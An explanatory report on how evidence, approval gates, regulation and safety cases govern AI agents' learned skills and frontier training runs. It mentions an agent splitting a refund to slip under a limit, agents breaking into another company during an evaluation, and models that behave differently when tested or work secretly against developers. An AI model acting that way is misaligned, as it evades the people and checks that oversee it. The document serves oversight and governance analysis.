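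Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, measured how many unnecessary reviews a cautious system creates. Their system, VeriWeave, uses fixed rules to allow an action, refuse it or send it to a person. Two people independently labelled 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. They would have allowed 80, refused 50 and sent 20 to review. VeriWeave wrongly allowed none, but it sent 30 of the 80 harmless cases to review, so 30 of its 50 reviews were unnecessary. The developers had also provisionally marked those 30 cases for review, which suggests the rules were too cautious.

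A language model, Gemma 4 31B, made only four errors on the same scenarios, and each sent a case to a person. It might save reviewers considerable time. But only 70 of the cases called for review or refusal, so a model that made no errors on them could still wrongly allow up to 4.2% of such cases. The two labellers agreed on all 150 cases, so the scenarios were probably clearer than real ones. The experiment counted reviews but didn't test whether reviewers become careless as the queue grows, so it isn't evidence of approval fatigue.

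An operator can also write the points that need approval into the skill itself, as Liu (2026) proposes in *Contractual Skills*. Liu tested eight models with simulated tools and collected 192 records. Skills usually made the models attempt fewer high-risk actions, but the effect varied by model. Liu concludes that the tools must still enforce the rules, as the shop's code does with the $200 limit.

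### Evidence for each action

An agent using a skill with an excellent record can still pay a customer $150 that the shop doesn't owe. Some designs therefore require evidence for each action, whatever skill the agent uses.

VeriWeave's rules specify which types of evidence an action needs. Weak documents can't replace a missing approval, however many there are. A prohibition overrides any permission, and an action that no rule covers goes to a person. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report no wrongly allowed action in 60,000 synthetic cases. As in Metere's simulations, this result was partly built in, because the answer key followed the same principles as the system. The system wrongly allowed 28.7% of all cases without the evidence check, 21.2% when prohibitions no longer overrode permissions, and 12.8% when unknown actions no longer went to a person. Some actions go to a person even when all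 the evidence is in order. For example, documents can show that a software release passed its tests, but a named person still has to accept responsibility for it.

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, takes the model from professions such as medicine, where a doctor may reason freely but can't prescribe a controlled drug without a valid licence. The paper's examples are prescribing and software deployment. A refund could work in the same way:

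1. The agent announces the refund to a separate program, the hub. The hub returns a random identifier and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects signed statements. The carrier confirms the delivery date, and the payment provider confirms any earlier refunds. Each statement contains the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse it for another refund.
3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and applies the shop's rules to the facts.
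4. If the rules permit the refund, the hub pays it or gives the agent a permission for this action only. Otherwise the agent can't pay, because it has no access of its own to the payment system.

This would stop a skill that counts the 30 days from dispatch, as long as the shop's own rule counts them from delivery. It would also work for an untested skill and keep working after a change of model.

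The hub can't verify that a signed statement is true. Facts can also change between the check and the payment, although a short expiry time limits this. Salfeld-Nebgen also warns that an agent could break a harmful goal into steps that are each permitted. For example, it could split a $350 refund into two payments below $200 unless the rule applies to the total. The paper presents a working prototype but no measurements of errors, delays or cost.

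Collecting several signed statements may be worthwhile for a refund, but hardly every time the agent looks up an order or answers a question about delivery times. The hub also controls only the actions that someone has listed. For other actions, the shop still has to rely on evidence about the skill.

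## Who requires this evidence today?

The shop decided for itself how many test orders issue_refund had to pass and which payments needed a manager's approval. For most learned skills, nobody outside the company sets such requirements. Binding rules exist mainly where a mistake can injure people or make them lose a job or a loan. Most of what technology companies publish about testing skills and agents is voluntary.

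### Approving changes before they happen

Makers of medical devices have the same problem as the shop. A device that contains a neural network can improve with retraining, but the regulator hasn't examined the retrained version. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has offered an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes future changes as part of its application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

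The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer plans and the performance the changed device should reach.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
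- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

The FDA's current edition, from August 2025, recommends the same contents. Both editions are advice, so a manufacturer may propose another approach, but an authorised plan is binding. If a manufacturer releases a significant update without following its plan, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can have it seized or go to court to stop its sale.

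The FDA thus approves an admission gate instead of each candidate. The gate can run without a person, since the guidance covers devices whose software retrains and updates itself, but the FDA has to review every kind of change in the plan beforehand. The guidance also recommends stricter test data than most of the skill optimisers use: data the model has never seen, generally from other sites than the training data. For the shop, that would mean testing issue_refund on another branch's orders.

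Caption Guidance was an early device with a change control plan. The software guides a nurse or doctor in moving an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. In one study supporting the application, eight nurses without expertise in ultrasound used it to take pictures, and five cardiologists judged the quality of the pictures. The FDA authorised the software in February 2020, before section 515C existed, and in its January 2021 action plan singled out the manufacturer's use of a change control plan.

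Suppose the manufacturer now wants to retrain the network so that it works better on patients with obesity. Under the current procedure, this invented update would go as follows:

1. The manufacturer checks whether its plan lists this change. If it doesn't, the manufacturer assesses the change under the ordinary rules and probably has to apply again.
2. It collects data, retrains the network and tests it exactly as the protocol prescribes.
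3. If the new version reaches every pass mark, the manufacturer documents the change and releases the update. If it misses one, the plan doesn't permit the release.
4. It updates the label, so that users know what has changed and how well the new version performs.

A version that guided lung scans instead of heart scans would have a different intended use, so it would generally need a new application no matter how well it performed.

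Changes made under a plan also can't serve as the standard for other products. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are equivalent to a device already authorised. If that device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA examined, before any changes under the plan.

### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest evidence requirements for *high-risk* systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or rate people's creditworthiness, and safety components of products such as lifts. The *provider* must show through a *conformity assessment* that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider is, broadly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. For hiring and credit systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

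Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A credit system that learns only from the customers it approved has this problem, because it gets no data on whether the people it rejected would have paid.

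Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes to a learning system do not count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's arrangement, but no authority has to approve the list of changes for a credit or hiring system.

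None of these duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Act's introductory recitals treat such a change as equivalent to a substantial modification, so an update could bring an older system under the law.

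### Freezing the model before it flies

Aviation regulators have so far mostly avoided the problem by not letting models learn in service. A 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers models that developers train before approval and then freeze. Developers can still retrain a model on the ground, but the new weights are a design change, and developers need fresh evidence for them before installing them in an aircraft.

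The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which changes during operation. Neither document is a binding certification standard. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and opened them to consultation. The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE have also been drafting a joint process for certifying machine learning in aircraft, which likewise starts with models trained in advance.

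Freezing the model makes the evidence easier to interpret, because the tested model and the one in use are identical. However, nothing the aircraft encounters in flight can change the model until the next approved version.

### A new skill on a Tuesday afternoon

None of these regimes covers issue_refund, because it isn't a medical device or an aircraft part, and handling refunds isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Suppose the shop also lets customers pay in instalments. After helping staff with dozens of applications, the agent writes a skill called approve_instalments, which estimates from past orders how likely a customer is to pay. This skill rates people's creditworthiness, which is on the EU's list. Once the high-risk rules apply, the shop would have to work out who is responsible for the skill.

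The agent can't be the provider, because the Act's definition covers only people and organisations. Until Tuesday, the company that sold the agent was its provider, and the shop was a *deployer*, an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. This rule would fit fairly well if a manager had told the agent to rate customers.

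The Act doesn't settle what happens if nobody told the agent to run credit checks. It defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider intends, including as expressed in its instructions and advertising, so the shop could argue that it changed nothing. A seller that advertises an agent able to learn any office task might have included credit checks in that purpose without meaning to. The most plausible reading is that the shop becomes responsible at the latest when it notices the skill and keeps using it, but the Act doesn't state this.

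Now suppose that the seller had the system assessed for credit decisions from the start. The question is then whether it foresaw the new skill. The Act requires a "detailed description" of predetermined changes, together with the measures that keep the system compliant. A sentence that the agent "may create new skills" hardly meets that standard. A list of permitted kinds of skill, each with a test it has to pass, might. The Act tells the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and on this point they will matter more than most commentary. On the same reading, four skills written that afternoon would have different consequences:

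| What the new skill does | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|
| Changes the layout of letters to applicants | No. Nobody planned it, but it doesn't affect compliance |
| Adjusts the approval threshold within limits that the provider documented and assessed | No, because the provider determined the change in advance |
| Starts to use applicants' postcodes | Probably, because nobody planned it and it could make decisions less accurate or more biased |
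| Uses credit ratings to screen job applicants | Yes, because the intended purpose has changed |

Someone has to sort the skills into these rows before the agent uses them. If the agent sorts them itself, it is judging its own work.

The other two regimes would be stricter. The FDA expects a plan to contain specific modifications, so a medical agent could adjust a listed function but probably not invent a new one. In an aircraft, a learned skill would have to wait for the next approved version. Both regimes would allow the agent to propose the skill in writing.

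The shop could instead train the refund routine into the model's weights. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest, as a rough criterion, that somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A small adapter for refunds would use far less. However, the criterion concerns duties for the underlying model and doesn't decide whether a system built on it is high-risk.

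### What do platforms require?

Google requires a skill to pass checks before it enters the company's repository, according to *Behind the scenes* (2026) by Samborski, who works on Google's public skills. Programs check the skill's header, length, folder layout, names and links, and an AI-assisted checklist covers its structure. Skill authors must also supply several test cases, each with a prompt and a set of expectations.

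Google then runs agents with and without the skill and compares how good their answers are, how often they complete the task, how long they take and how many tokens they use. It repeats the tests several times with different agent frameworks. It also retests the whole library every week, because a change to a model or a service can break a working skill. A named owner has to repair skills that get worse.

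The comparison can reveal a skill that makes the agent worse, as many self-written skills did in SkillsBench. But whoever writes a skill also writes its tests, and can use Google's agents and skills to help with both, so the tests may share the skill's mistakes. Samborski gives no pass mark, number of runs or results. When Google publishes a skill, it removes the test cases and the owner's name. The shop can know that Google tests its skills, but it doesn't receive the evidence for the skill it installs.

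The requirements are lower elsewhere. The SKILL.md format has no field for test results, so Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have no standard record of evidence to check. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from sources they trust, and to read any others carefully before installing them. ClawHub's scans check for malicious code but don't show whether a skill works.

Some platforms instead offer controls that apply when an agent uses a skill. Google Cloud lets an administrator write rules in ordinary language and checks an agent's requests to load or run a skill against them. One example rule forbids loading any skill that can send messages once the agent has read a web page or an incoming email. For the shop, this would block the agent from combining track_parcel with a messaging skill. But the administrator has to think of the rule, and a skill can satisfy it without any test results.

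Standards bodies have started to work on the subject, also on a voluntary basis. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has listed the ten main risks of agent skills, including malicious skills and skills with too many permissions. The list helps a shop decide what to look for, but it doesn't establish how many trials are enough.

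### Safety cases for training runs

The newest proposals concern the models that agents run on. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states its claims, gives evidence for them and explains why the evidence is sufficient. Industries in which failures can kill people have long used such arguments.

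On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed moving this argument from deployment to training. The company says anyone training a frontier model should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a reinforcement learning run. The proposal responds to a real change, which is that models can now cause harm before they are released. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation that preceded any release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models grow more complex in unexpected ways as they become more capable.

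The guidelines cover the training itself, the containment of the model and the monitoring of what it does. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, summarises the main items:

| Part of the argument | Evidence and controls that OpenAI lists |
|---|---|
| Training | Automated and human review of training data, better-tuned graders, repair of tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and checks for whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test |
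| Containment | Several layers of isolation, constant attempts to break out of them, and tamper-proof records of all agent activity |
| Monitoring | Systems that catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, with a deadline for responding to urgent alerts. If nobody responds in time, the run pauses automatically |
| Review | A "dissent report" by another member of staff who looks for holes in the argument, followed by a decision by senior leaders |

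The senior leaders include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run as soon as someone discovers a defeater, which is a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole. Most admission gates for skills have no provision for defeaters.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the guidelines far better than current practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One objection is that a list of known risks covers only those that somebody listed. Another, which also applies to skills, is that an attempt at misbehaviour should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. If a skill tries to contact an unknown server and the sandbox blocks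 the connection, the shop has learned something important about the skill even though it lost nothing.

Much depends on who judges the argument. The person who writes the dissent report and everyone with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It had also signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside organisations whose assessments are to complement the safety cases.

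Apollo's part shows what a precise claim about a model can look like. As thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six of its staff will spend four months testing four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for working secretly against its developers.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks don't bring out such behaviour.
- The model hasn't attempted it during use inside the company.
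- If the model reasoned about doing so, OpenAI could detect it.

Any one of the four claims could be false while the others are true, so the assessors need separate evidence for each. Apollo plans to publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

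### Which of these commitments bind anyone?

OpenAI imposed the safety cases on itself and can change them. The same is true of the White House Accord, which six US companies signed on 29 September. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists its four commitments: internal controls during training and deployment, a team to oversee them, an outside assessment, and a board committee that receives the reports. According to the newsletter, all four are voluntary and go little further than what the companies had already promised. The accord leaves open whether to turn them into law later.

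Binding rules for frontier models deal with the developer's general safety practices. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. California's act is law, while signing the EU code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI adds that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. A business can't infer from these rules or practices that a particular skill its agent wrote is safe.

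OpenAI has since proposed requiring all companies to show adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves enforcement and the role of governments open. OpenAI would set the levels partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published. If companies measured capability differently, the requirement would take effect at a different point for each.

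### What can general agents take from the older regimes?

The most useful part of the FDA's approach is that the manufacturer fixes the permitted changes and the test before seeing the new version. The shop could do the same for issue_refund. Its plan might let the agent change how it looks up orders and words its messages, as long as each new version refunds the right amount on a set number of fresh test orders and contacts no unknown server. The plan would exclude any change to the $200 limit or to who receives the money. If the agent found a better way to look up orders, it could start using it the same day if it passed the tests, but a person would have to review any change to the limit.

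This works because refunds are a narrow task. A tester can list the kinds of orders that occur, collect examples and calculate the right answers. Similarly, the FDA expects test data to represent the patients and places a device is intended for. But nobody can collect a representative sample of everything a general office agent might do. If the agent invents a skill for a new kind of task, there may be no test cases until somebody writes them.

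Under the older rules, whether a change requires a new assessment also depends on the device's purpose. Ultrasound software for the heart has clearly changed its purpose if it starts to guide lung scans. But if a company sells an agent for "any office task", almost no new skill changes its purpose, so this test would hardly ever lead to a new assessment. Regulators could avoid the problem by looking at what a skill can affect, such as payments, medical records or job applications, instead of how the seller describes the agent. The EU's list of high-risk uses already does this in part.

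Freezing transfers fairly well to agents, because a skill library is easier to freeze than a person's working habits. The shop's agent could propose new skills all week but use only the library version the shop approved last Monday. It would learn more slowly, and an urgent repair would need its own procedure. But that week's test results would all apply to the same set of skills and their combinations, and the shop would know which version to restore if something went wrong.

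Penalties are harder to copy. A manufacturer that ignores its change control plan risks losing the right to sell the device. If a skill's publisher ignores its own test plan, a registry can remove the skill and perhaps ban the account, but the publisher can often return under another name. The shop can write penalties into a contract with a known supplier. It can't do that with its own agent, so for skills the agent writes, the code that refuses to load an unapproved version has to replace the penalty.
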